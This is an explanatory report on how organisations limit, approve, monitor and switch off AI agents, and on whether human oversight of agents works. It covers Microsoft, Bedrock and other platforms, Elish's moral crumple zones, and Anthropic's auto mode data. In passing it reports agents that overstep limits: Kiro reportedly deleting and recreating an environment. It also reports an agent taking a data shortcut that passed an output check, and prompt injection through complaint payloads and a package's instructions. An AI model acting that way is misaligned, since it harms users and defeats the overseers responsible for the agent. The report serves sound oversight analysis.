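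The layers are useful because they fail in different ways. A hidden instruction might mislead the main model without reaching the critic, and if the critic wrongly approves an action, the origin list may still block it. But Google initially released a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent could act, with no separate list for reading. Parker describes automated attacks that test the system but gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how much protection each layer adds. Google also expected to adjust the limits to avoid getting in users' way.

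### When fixed limits do not fit

Critics object that a limit set in advance will later block something useful. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. It would fail a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, or one who never wants an agent to share passport details. Letting users write their own rules does not fully solve this. Yan cites tests of the research system Janus with simulated users, in which a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

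When limits block their work, people may make the rules so broad that they provide almost no protection, even though they still look like limits in a settings file. Anthropic reported that nearly half of the active users of Claude Code in the terminal had written rules that allowed practically any command.

Software can enforce a limit without refusing everything outside it. NemoClaw intercepts connections to unlisted hosts and lets an operator approve them, so a missing entry delays the task rather than making it fail. Yan's system also prompts the user when no rule fits or when it can't confidently classify a tool. This adds prompts, but only for cases that nobody settled in advance. The approach relies on people answering those prompts well, but in Yan's experiment participants chose "ask" for most rules and then approved many actions that went beyond the task.

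Another reply is to set limits separately for each task, as Chrome does. An agent that needs a supermarket's website today does not need permanent access to it. Seven of the 21 proposals use AI to predict suitable permissions from the task or its context. This saves the user work and adapts to new situations, but the model may predict permissions that are too broad. Given "Sort out my inbox", it could include permission to delete emails, and the software would then enforce a limit that allows what the user feared.

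OpenClaw's advice is to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as confidence grows. An agent that lacks a permission usually causes a visible, temporary problem, but one with too much access may do something irreversible before anyone notices. This reasoning is convincing for email deletion and bank transfers, but less so when delay causes harm, for example if an agent cannot cancel a fraudulent order before it ships.

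Enforced limits also cannot catch mistakes that fall within them. If the refund agent pays £34 to the wrong J. Patel, it has used a permitted service and stayed below the spending limit. An employee or a reviewing model might notice the error, but only if they see the complaint as well as the payment. Most products therefore combine enforced limits with approval prompts or automatic review. The limits are best suited to capping the damage an agent can do, for example by restricting how much money it can move in a day.

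Setting that maximum is simplest when the agent serves one person. OpenClaw warns that when several people can message the same agent, each of them can direct it to use any of its permissions. A shop assistant who isn't authorized to issue refunds could then get one issued by asking an agent that is. Michael and Roesner make a similar point about customer service agents, which must help many people without letting any of them decide what the agent may do. In such cases, someone other than the person making the request has to set the limits.

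## The case for central control by the organisation that deploys agents

Supporters of central control think an organisation should limit its agents much as it limits its staff, because the person who sets an agent to work often lacks the authority to decide what it may do. They want the organisation to keep a list of its agents, give each one an identity, set its permissions and record what it does.

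The case for central control is strongest for agents that run unattended. If a customer's complaint starts a refund agent at three in the morning, no employee is there to answer a prompt, and the customer shouldn't set the agent's limits. The employee who built the agent may have changed jobs, so someone else has to be able to find it, take it over and switch it off. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) describes agents that belong to the organisation and stay in place after any one employee has moved on.

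Large organisations also have too many agents to manage one at a time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. Even if every employee chose sensible limits, the bank could hardly ask each of them which agents can change a customer's account. Agents built on a shared platform also share its faults. If a template gives agents too much access, every agent built from it has that access, so it makes sense to correct the template centrally.

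### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can act with the permissions of its user, of the person who built it (the maker), or of an identity of its own. Suppose a personnel manager builds an agent that answers questions about leave, and a warehouse worker asks it how many sick days a colleague has taken. If the agent uses the worker's permissions, it cannot open the colleague's record. If it uses the manager's permissions, it can open the record and may well give the worker the number. If it has its own identity, it can open only what an administrator has given it access to. With access to just the leave policy and the holiday calendar, it could not answer the question for anyone, including the manager.

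In Microsoft Copilot Studio, agents that start automatically have mostly used the maker's permissions. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* warns that people who use such an agent might be able to use the maker's credentials to reach data or make the agent act. Reshmee's *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* explains that an agent running in the background cannot stop to ask someone to sign in, so every tool needs credentials that already work. Microsoft has since added an alternative, which a notice reproduced by itelio announced as a preview from 30 July 2026. Makers can share an agent with colleagues, and it then runs in the background with each colleague's own credentials.

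Copilot Studio also gives every new agent an identity in Entra, the Microsoft service that manages who can sign in to what. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that customers cannot opt out. Some Microsoft pages give May 2026 as the start date for this, while others give July. In an October preview, an agent can have its own account with a mailbox and a presence in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service.

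With separate identities, administrators can tell an agent's actions from an employee's and withdraw the agent's access without locking the employee out. But an agent's permissions are set separately from its identity. Before an agent can read Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, someone must create a user for it and assign that user security roles, according to Microsoft. An agent with its own identity may also have a trigger that runs on its maker's credentials. Administrators therefore can't tell what an agent can open just from seeing it in the Entra list.

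Each arrangement has a typical failure. An agent with its user's permissions can do everything the user can, so a finance director's agent has extensive permissions. An agent with its own broad permissions can let anyone allowed to message it bypass the limits on their own access. A shared agent that runs unattended is probably safest with its own identity and narrow permissions, but only if someone keeps those permissions narrow.

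### How Microsoft's controls work

Companies build agents in Copilot Studio and can manage them with Agent 365, which Microsoft released in May 2026. Miller's analyst report *Agent 365* (2025, updated June 2026) describes the product as a set of features from several Microsoft services rather than a single service, and notes that some were still in preview. The services include Entra, Purview for data protection and auditing, and Defender for security.

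Administrators limit what agents can reach mainly through policies. A data policy can restrict which triggers agent makers may use, or block event triggers entirely. Conditional Access, a set of rules about who may sign in and under what conditions, can block agent identities. However, KBY Technologies describes several gaps in Conditional Access. It does not cover access by API key, a password that one program uses to access another, and it does not work alongside Microsoft's basic "Security defaults" setting. A policy written for users also leaves out agents that have user accounts, so a company that applies a rule to "all users" may wrongly assume the rule covers these agents.

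Whether a person must approve an agent's actions depends on the agent's maker. A Microsoft (2026) roadmap entry describes a software-enforced switch that makes an agent pause before using a particular tool, such as one that sends email or processes payments. A person then sees what the agent intends to do and can deny it, approve it once or approve it for the session. In September 2026, Microsoft still listed the switch as in development but planned to release it that month. Makers can also add an approval stage to an agent flow, a fixed sequence of automated steps. Microsoft offers these stages only in agent flows, so they don't cover tools that an agent calls directly.

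An administrator can stop an agent in several ways, with different effects. According to Microsoft, blocking an agent in the Microsoft 365 admin center prevents anyone in the organisation from using it, but for agents built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, the block affects only their availability in Copilot Chat. This guidance covers people's access to agents and does not mention runs triggered by an event. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* describes a stronger measure that prevents an agent from signing in at all. That should stop any tool that relies on the agent's own identity, but a tool that uses the maker's credentials might keep working. If an agent is issuing wrong refunds, it would be sensible to turn off its trigger as well.

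Deletion is a poor way to stop an agent in an emergency because it is irreversible. KBY Technologies points out that deleting an agent also deletes its identity, so the organisation should export the audit trail first. If the problem is only that the owner has left, an administrator can assign a new one. The new owner gets full editing rights and any files the previous owner uploaded, some of which the previous owner may not have meant to share.

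Copilot Studio's Activity page shows each trigger and the agent's response step by step. Microsoft also sends agents' activity to Purview, where investigators can search it, and the admin center summarises the last 30 days. As of 2025, Purview's standard service kept audit records for 180 days, and Copilot Studio kept conversation transcripts for 30 days by default. If a customer complained about a refund after six weeks, the shop might still have the audit record but not the conversation.

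The table separates what a customer gets by default from what it must set up or buy.

| Control in Copilot Studio and Agent 365 | By default | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An identity for each new agent | On, with no opt-out | Possibly migrate agents created before May 2026 |
| Changes to data through Work IQ, which connects agents to a company's work information | On, within the organisation's permissions and policies | Restrict it where agents should only read |
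| Human approval before a tool runs | Not required | The maker requires it for each tool |
| Approval stage in an agent flow | Absent | The maker adds it |
| Entra's security features for agents | Not included in most plans | Buy Agent 365, licensed per user, or the Microsoft 365 E7 plan that includes it |
| Conditional Access for agents | No policy | Hold the right licences, then write and test the policies |

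Microsoft's pages give different licence requirements for Conditional Access. *Disable agent identities* mentions only a basic paid version of Entra, whereas the page that KBY Technologies quotes requires either E7, or Agent 365 plus another paid plan. Either way, some customers can see their agents' identities but cannot apply Conditional Access policies to them.

Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, reports that ordinary users will be able to create blueprints, the templates for agent identities, as well as individual agents. Administrators will get a setting to control this, but it will allow blueprint creation by default. The default is convenient for small teams that want to experiment, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that administrators decide which agents exist.

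### Agents on other companies' platforms

Many companies build agents on more than one platform, so an inventory that covers only Microsoft's platform is incomplete. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that Agent 365 would give Entra identities to agents from Salesforce Agentforce, ServiceNow, Amazon's AgentCore and several other platforms. The rollout was due to finish in December. Once a customer connects a platform, the registry lists each agent's owner and tools. For some platforms, it also records what someone asked the agent to do, what it did and whether it succeeded. An administrator can then find a Salesforce agent without opening Salesforce, but the detailed settings for what the agent may do and when it must ask for approval remain largely on the platform where the company built it.

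Salesforce's settings broadly resemble Microsoft's. As of 2025, an Agentforce agent for employees worked with the permissions of the person using it, while one that served customers ran as a separate agent user whose permissions an administrator set. The person building an agent chose which actions it could take and could require confirmation for individual actions. Administrators could deactivate an agent, and Salesforce's customers could choose to collect audit data on its conversations. Salesforce kept its log of changes to settings for 180 days.

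ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests such as IT problems. In 2025 it offered a similar choice for each tool. In supervised mode the agent waited for a person to approve the step, and in autonomous mode it went ahead without approval. An agent could run with the permissions of whoever started it or with those of a designated AI user. Administrators could deactivate an agent and inspect a record of the steps in each run.

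### User confirmation and return of control in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock leaves more of the work to software developers. In its original agent service, as documented in 2025, a developer defined the actions an agent could take and gave it a role in Amazon's access system that limited the data and services it could reach. By default, Bedrock ran each action as soon as the model requested it. The developer could change this with either of two features.

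When user confirmation is on, Bedrock pauses before it runs an action and sends the details to the company's own application. The application might show an employee "Refund £34 for order 1182" with buttons to accept or decline. If the employee accepts, Bedrock runs the refund. If the employee declines, the agent receives the refusal and continues without the refund.

With return of control, Bedrock gives the application the name of the action and the values the model generated, such as the order number and amount, instead of running the action itself. The application carries out the refund and returns the result so the agent can write the email. This lets the company run its own checks before making the refund. Its code could compare the amount with what the customer paid, refuse a second refund on the same order or pass anything above £50 to a manager.

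The difference matters when the model gets a detail wrong, such as giving the price of a £24 order as £34. User confirmation relies on the employee noticing the mistake, but with return of control the application can look up the price. Neither feature guarantees that a person decides, because Bedrock sends both kinds of request to software, and a developer could write an application that automatically approves every request.

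Developers could stop a Bedrock agent from taking certain actions by disabling those actions or removing permissions from the agent's role. Bedrock did not log the model's inputs and outputs by default, so a company that had not turned logging on might have very little to examine after its agent issued a wrong refund. Customers who turned it on chose where to store the records and how long to keep them.

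### From design to an event-triggered run

The refund agent shows how a workflow designed with human approval can end up running without it. In Copilot Studio, the maker first defines what the agent can do: find an order, issue a refund and send an email. When it runs, the agent chooses among these actions but cannot add new ones. The maker then adds a trigger for new messages in the complaints mailbox and authorises it with their own account. Each new message produces a payload, which is text with information about the event and sometimes extra instructions.

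According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, the maker tests the agent before publication by causing the event once, selecting the resulting payload and starting the run by hand. A map displays each step. Because a person starts every test run and can watch every action, the workflow may seem better supervised than it will be after publication, when the agent responds automatically to each complaint. Copilot Studio warns the maker about the use of their credentials before the agent is published.

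Suppose a complaint about a toaster comes in overnight. The trigger sends the message to the agent, which reads it, finds the order, refunds the customer and sends an apology. The Activity page records these steps, but nobody has to look at it. For that run, the agent's instructions include the customer's text as well as the maker's, and the agent acts with the maker's access. If the message contained a prompt injection, the maker's permissions would determine how much damage it could do.

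The maker might have wanted a supervisor to approve each refund but expressed this only as an instruction, such as "check with a supervisor first". The model can miss or lose that instruction, and the payload can contradict it. For example, if the payload includes the instruction "refund the customer when the photo shows the wrong item", the agent has conflicting instructions, which Microsoft warns can cause errors or unexpected results.

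Makers may also remove approval steps because waiting for approval makes unattended runs fail. Microsoft says that an agent can't continue a session that was interrupted because it couldn't get information it needed, and that an agent can run autonomously only if every action works without the user's input. A maker who finds that 40 complaints stalled overnight has a reason to remove the question that stalled them. The new approval switch for individual tools sends its requests to the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams. This works well in a conversation, but when an email starts the run, it is less clear who would see the request or how much "approve for the session" would cover.

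A company can also replace the human approver with a model. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* describes a stage in which a model checks a request against the company's rules, approves or rejects it, and gives a reason. According to itelio's copy of another notice, the workflow's maker decides whether the decision is automatic or a person can veto it. Microsoft postponed the feature's general release, planned for October 2025. A workflow diagram may still label this stage an approval, so a manager may need to ask whether a person or a model approves.

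A person can stay involved in an event-triggered run. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* describes a step that pauses the workflow, emails questions to named reviewers and continues with their answers. The shop could use it to ask a supervisor whether a colleague has already promised a replacement. Microsoft's *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, a training exercise, combines AI decisions with human approval stages. The shop could similarly let a model handle small refunds and send larger ones to a supervisor, though some customers would then have to wait until morning.

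### What administrators cannot inspect or foresee

Critics object that administrators control everything around the model but cannot inspect the model itself. Administrators can see that an agent has permission to issue refunds, but not whether it will give one to a customer who is angry but doesn't qualify. An agent can also change without any decision by the company. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent's risks shift when its model is updated, it gains tools or its credentials change.

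Supporters can reply that employers cannot inspect an employee's mind either, yet still limit what the employee can sign. The comparison is fair for spending limits but weaker for judgement, because an employer can learn something by questioning an employee. Hsu and colleagues suggest, more practically, that a company should make a specific claim about each agent in use, covering how autonomously it works, where, which actions it may take and what contains it. The claim would expire after a set period or when something important changes, and the company would then have to test the agent again.

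The customer also depends on Microsoft for part of the control. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* states that nobody in the customer's organisation, including administrators, can generate the tokens an agent uses to prove its identity. Under the older system, some administrators could create secrets for an agent, and anyone who stole a secret could have impersonated the agent. The change removes that danger, but customers now have to trust a mechanism that Microsoft fully controls.

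Another objection is that a platform cannot foresee every use. Rules that suit most agents will be too loose for one that pays suppliers and too strict for one that books meeting rooms. Hsu and colleagues propose that the platform set only a ceiling. For every agent, it would block certain kinds of action in software, cap how autonomously the agent can work and prevent it from reaching data outside its task. Each team could then set tighter limits for its own agents. Hsu and colleagues state that a ceiling establishes only that agents are contained, not that they do their jobs well.

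Central control also makes administrators' mistakes more serious. KBY Technologies gives the example of an administrator who disables an unfamiliar Microsoft application in the company's list. If that application is the blueprint behind Copilot Studio's agents, staff can no longer create, copy or restore agents. Microsoft recommends that administrators run Conditional Access policies in a mode that only reports what they would do before enforcing them, which is good advice for any rule that applies to every agent at once.

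### Monitoring agents and monitoring workers

A record of what an agent did is often also a record of what an employee asked for, especially when the agent mostly waits for instructions. If a worker asks an agent to rewrite an email to a union representative or explain the sick pay rules, the employer could learn something from the log that the worker never intended to disclose. Agent 365's registry can hold such requests for some connected platforms, and its analytics cover usage by team.

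The controls extend to employees' computers. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers in a preview programme could see which devices were running OpenClaw and block common ways of running it. It planned to add Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent later. Companies have good reason to want this, since an agent that an employee has installed privately may have access to company email without any of the limits described above. But managers can also use the device information to see which employees have been experimenting with agents.

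Supporters reply that separate identities for agents help protect workers, because investigators can examine an agent's actions without searching through everything the employee did. Microsoft's November announcement included controls to restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's own access. The argument is most convincing for agents that work alone. When an agent works with its user's permissions and at the user's request, the record of its actions overlaps almost completely with the record of the user's. A company could reduce the monitoring of employees by logging tool calls in detail but restricting who can read the conversations, and by deciding beforehand not to use the conversations to assess performance. Microsoft's tools make such monitoring possible, but they are not evidence that employers do it.

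### How companies use these controls

There is little independent evidence about how companies use these controls. Microsoft says organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by November 2026, but registration does not show that anyone has reviewed an agent's permissions or would notice if it misbehaved. Microsoft's admin center has a standing task for handling agents without an owner, which suggests that such agents are common enough to need one. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but this figure measures interest in agents rather than oversight of them.

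The most relevant independent account comes from banking, an industry with long experience of controlling risk. Hsu and colleagues report that many financial institutions struggle to say, in consistent terms, which agents are in use, what they may do and what contains them. They add that US banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. Their paper is a working draft that proposes a remedy, and it gives no figures for how many institutions have this problem. Still, if banks find it hard to keep an inventory of agents, a shop with one part-time administrator is unlikely to do better just by buying the software.

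Hsu and colleagues also suggest ways to check whether a control is real. A company's claim that people supervise an agent fails if the approval logs show that they accept requests by reflex. Its claim about what the agent may do fails if the agent's actual permissions are broader, and a safeguard does not count if it is documented but missing from the running system. The shop could start by comparing its refund agent's actual permissions with what the owner thinks they are.

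## The case that user controls cannot make agents accountable

Most of the controls described so far depend on a user to answer prompts, an employee to choose settings or an administrator to switch an agent off. Some critics argue that a control doesn't help someone who lacks the knowledge, time or power to use it. It may even make things worse, because the company that provided the control can blame that person when the agent fails.

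Suppose the shop tells an employee to approve every refund its agent proposes, 300 a day, on top of their other work. The prompt gives the customer's name and the amount but not the complaint, and the manager judges the employee by how quickly they clear the queue. When a refund goes to the wrong customer, the log records that the employee clicked "approve", but not who set the pace or who left the complaint out of the prompt.

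An outage at Amazon in December 2025 involving Kiro, its coding agent, led to a dispute over whether the agent or its user was at fault. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the Financial Times that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. One senior employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

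Amazon may be right about the permissions. But it also told The Stack that it had since "implemented numerous safeguards", which suggests that others besides the engineer could have prevented the outage.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation.

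One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers mainly blamed human error.

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly when the plane stalled. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that they monitored more than they flew. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts on other aircraft.

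Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes. She argues that the people who designed and managed these systems had made those mistakes more likely, and received less of the blame.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault. People may be easier to blame when they seem to have had a chance to intervene. A confirmation prompt makes it look as if the user had that chance, even if the prompt omits the detail that would have exposed the agent's mistake. However, Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

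### What people need in order to oversee an agent

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) apply this idea to AI agents. They criticise OpenAI for telling users of ChatGPT Agent "you're always in control" and argue that effective oversight has four components.

| Component | What the person needs | What this could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic understanding of what the agent can do and how it fails | Knowing that it sometimes confuses customers with the same surname |
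| Observation | A view of its steps and assumptions as well as the result | Seeing the complaint and the order it found |
| Control | Ways to direct and restrict its work | Being able to limit refunds to certain orders |
| Intervention | A chance to stop or correct it in time | Being able to cancel before the money moves |

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that companies tend to focus on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

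A team of biologists and computer scientists tested agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the output alone. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

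In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked a plot to make sure the left and right legs alternated, which quickly exposes some errors. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run and the plot will still look plausible.

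The team also debated how much to tell the agent in advance. A short prompt made the agent guess more of the method, but a detailed one could "smuggle a solution", as one researcher put it, because the scientists would already have done much of the thinking. Users who delegate work face a similar choice, since spelling out every detail can take as much effort as doing the task themselves.

These cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh do not report how often such errors occurred. The scientists were also looking for failures and had the expertise to recognise them. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence that checking an agent's work can be difficult and that a correct-looking result is not enough, but it doesn't show that people cannot oversee agents, because the scientists found the error in the fly case.

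### How using agents may weaken oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Agents make costly or irreversible mistakes that neither testing before release nor checking the final output can reliably catch, so people need to oversee them while they work.
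2. Companies leave almost all of this oversight to users, who are also trying to get their own work done.
3. Oversight demands more attention than people can usually give. Agents produce information faster than anyone can review it, and people tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, which is known as automation bias.
4. Relying on agents weakens the judgement and expertise that oversight requires. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over in an emergency.
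5. Companies may treat users' approvals as evidence of success when they train new models. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more of them, which would make oversight harder still.

They conclude that current ways of developing and deploying agents damage the oversight on which those agents depend.

The second premise fits many of the products described above, and experiments discussed later are relevant to the third. The first is easier to dispute. Supporters of reviewer models and enforced limits would agree that something must check an agent while it works, but not that it has to be a person.

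The fourth premise is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from aviation and other older automation, from people who wrote essays with chatbots, and from software developers' own accounts. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to someone who approves two purchases a week. The fifth premise is a warning about what could happen, since Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe the feedback loop as a possibility.

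They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They agree with another objection, that better tools would help, but say that a clearer screen would not relieve the fatigue of a long shift.

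Their remedies would change both products and workplaces. A product could ask reviewers to record their own decision before showing the agent's, which makes them less likely to just agree with it. An employer could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. It could also make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the actions they review.

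Planted errors seem especially useful because they show whether oversight works rather than whether somebody clicked. The shop could include a few refunds for the wrong customer among the 300, provided its software blocked them. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to punish the employee instead of reducing the workload. A shop with two employees would also struggle to rotate reviewers.

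### Making institutions justify their oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) made a similar case before the current generation of agents. It examined 41 policy documents, including laws and guidelines, covering uses such as risk scores for judges. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some emphasised human discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

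Green found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, most research suggested that people could not do this reliably, since they followed bad advice and often overrode good advice. Second, the policies made faulty systems look safe enough to use, and shifted responsibility for those systems from the leaders who adopted them to the staff who operated them.

In Detroit, for example, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the technology companies more responsible because they put the system into use.

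He would require a government agency, before using an algorithm, to explain in writing why it suits a particular decision and to provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve its use. A private company has no obvious equivalent of that approval, but it could still test its reviewers before relying on them.

Passi and Singh direct their recommendations at the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. They say builders should let users trace each part of a result to the steps behind it, provide clear controls, and explain what each control does. Builders should also show the information that suits the task and the user instead of everything at once. An expert doing high-stakes work might need the full trace, while a beginner might do better with alerts and a short summary.

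Deployers should insist on access to logs and independent review before they adopt an agent, and decide in advance what counts as an incident. Anyone they make responsible for oversight should have the time, training and authority to do it, including the power to stop the agent. Teams and the wider organisation should have their own review procedures, so that oversight doesn't depend entirely on one user.

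These are sensible ways to share the work, but Passi and Singh don't say what should happen to a company that ignores them. Whether it has to pay for the resulting harm depends on law and contracts.

### Whether any user control could work

There is much stronger evidence that many current controls work badly than that no user control could work. SiliconANGLE (2026) comes close to the second claim, arguing that people cannot meaningfully supervise systems that make millions of decisions per second. This argument is convincing for automated trading, but a refund agent may take only a few dozen consequential actions a day, and its deployer can choose which of them need a person's approval.

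Green doubts that better design could improve human oversight much, though he considers the question open. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Governments also tend to adopt algorithms because these predict better than people do, and then ask people to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

This problem is less serious when an agent acts for the person who oversees it. An employee who remembers that a colleague promised a replacement doesn't have to be better than the agent at searching records to check its work. Users are also usually the best judges of whether an email says what they mean. But the problem returns when people delegate work they don't understand, such as changing a server's settings.

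People may not need to monitor agents constantly either. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can have real control over an agent by setting its plans and values in advance. The £50 limit on refunds without approval, described earlier, is a simple example.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, have similar worries but more faith in human control. They argue that risks increase as people give up control, and they oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They favour semi-autonomous agents that people can reliably override. By this standard, a coding agent that writes and runs code only inside a sandbox would probably be acceptable.

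They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case supports keeping a person involved, but those people had independent information to check, which a user lacks if the prompt they see contains only the agent's own account of its action. The later paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi is largely about what else a person needs for such an override to work.

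### A veto without all the blame

Defenders of user controls can reply that people still need a veto over what an agent does in their name, even if they often fail to notice its mistakes. Removing the approval prompt would take away that veto without making the agent's maker any more accountable. The main critics do not propose removing it. Passi and Singh call users necessary to oversight, and Green rejects simply leaving algorithms to operate alone.

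A veto is useful only if the user can exercise it in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". The user also needs a realistic alternative to approving. If refusing a refund means the customer waits a week and the employee misses a target, the employee will probably approve it.

A person who can refuse an agent's action does not have to take the blame for every error. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against including people in a chain of delegation just to absorb liability. Green thinks operators should keep some responsibility, depending on whether it was reasonable to expect them to provide the oversight. On that view, an employee who approves a refund despite a clear warning that the name is wrong deserves some of the blame. An employee who has to approve 300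 refunds without seeing the complaints deserves much less, and the manager who set up the process deserves more.

A user's veto also does little for other people the agent affects. When a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer never sees an approval prompt, and the employee using the agent may not see one either if it asks for approval only before paying refunds. The customer needs to know that the shop has made a decision, and needs someone there with the authority to change it.

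## Do people refuse dangerous requests, and does a reviewing model refuse more

The power to veto an agent's actions is of little use if people approve nearly everything it asks to do. Much of the recent evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which published data on Claude Code in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default. The company had an interest in showing that its reviewing model does better than people, so how it measured each result matters.

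### What approval rates can show

Users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for the prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex because they may face dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work.

That may be right, but a high approval rate is weak evidence for it. If five in every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. OpenAI's reviewing model for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of requests. The 39% doesn't measure caution either, because someone may reject a safe plan just to have the work done differently. But it does show that users will say no when they have something to judge. Users usually see a plan while they are still thinking about the task,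 whereas a prompt interrupts them with a single command.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in the terminal had at least one rule that allowed shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had a very broad rule. About 5% of active users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any use of a programming language such as Python. Separately, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

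Skipped prompts are also a common factor in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts problems with user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. These reports cannot show how often prompts prevent damage, because few people report damage that was avoided.

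### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also measured refusals directly, in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

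The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 937 dangerous commands, and letting the testers veto commands as well would have caught only six more. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the dangerous commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to spot. This suggests that an ordinary user is unlikely to catch what the reviewing model misses.

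Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue but does not prove it, because Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about five out of six even early on.

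The choice of commands probably favoured auto mode, which does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. It missed 17% of real overreach in Anthropic's first published test, and far more when other researchers gave it deliberately ambiguous requests. A dangerous command can also look ordinary. Willison (2026) imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a download tool before running the package's tests. The tool actually steals data.

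Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode in this experiment. That rate matters because a tester who refused every prompt would have caught every dangerous command but got no work done. Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% was measured on a different set of actions, taken by agents at Anthropic.

### Harm in real sessions

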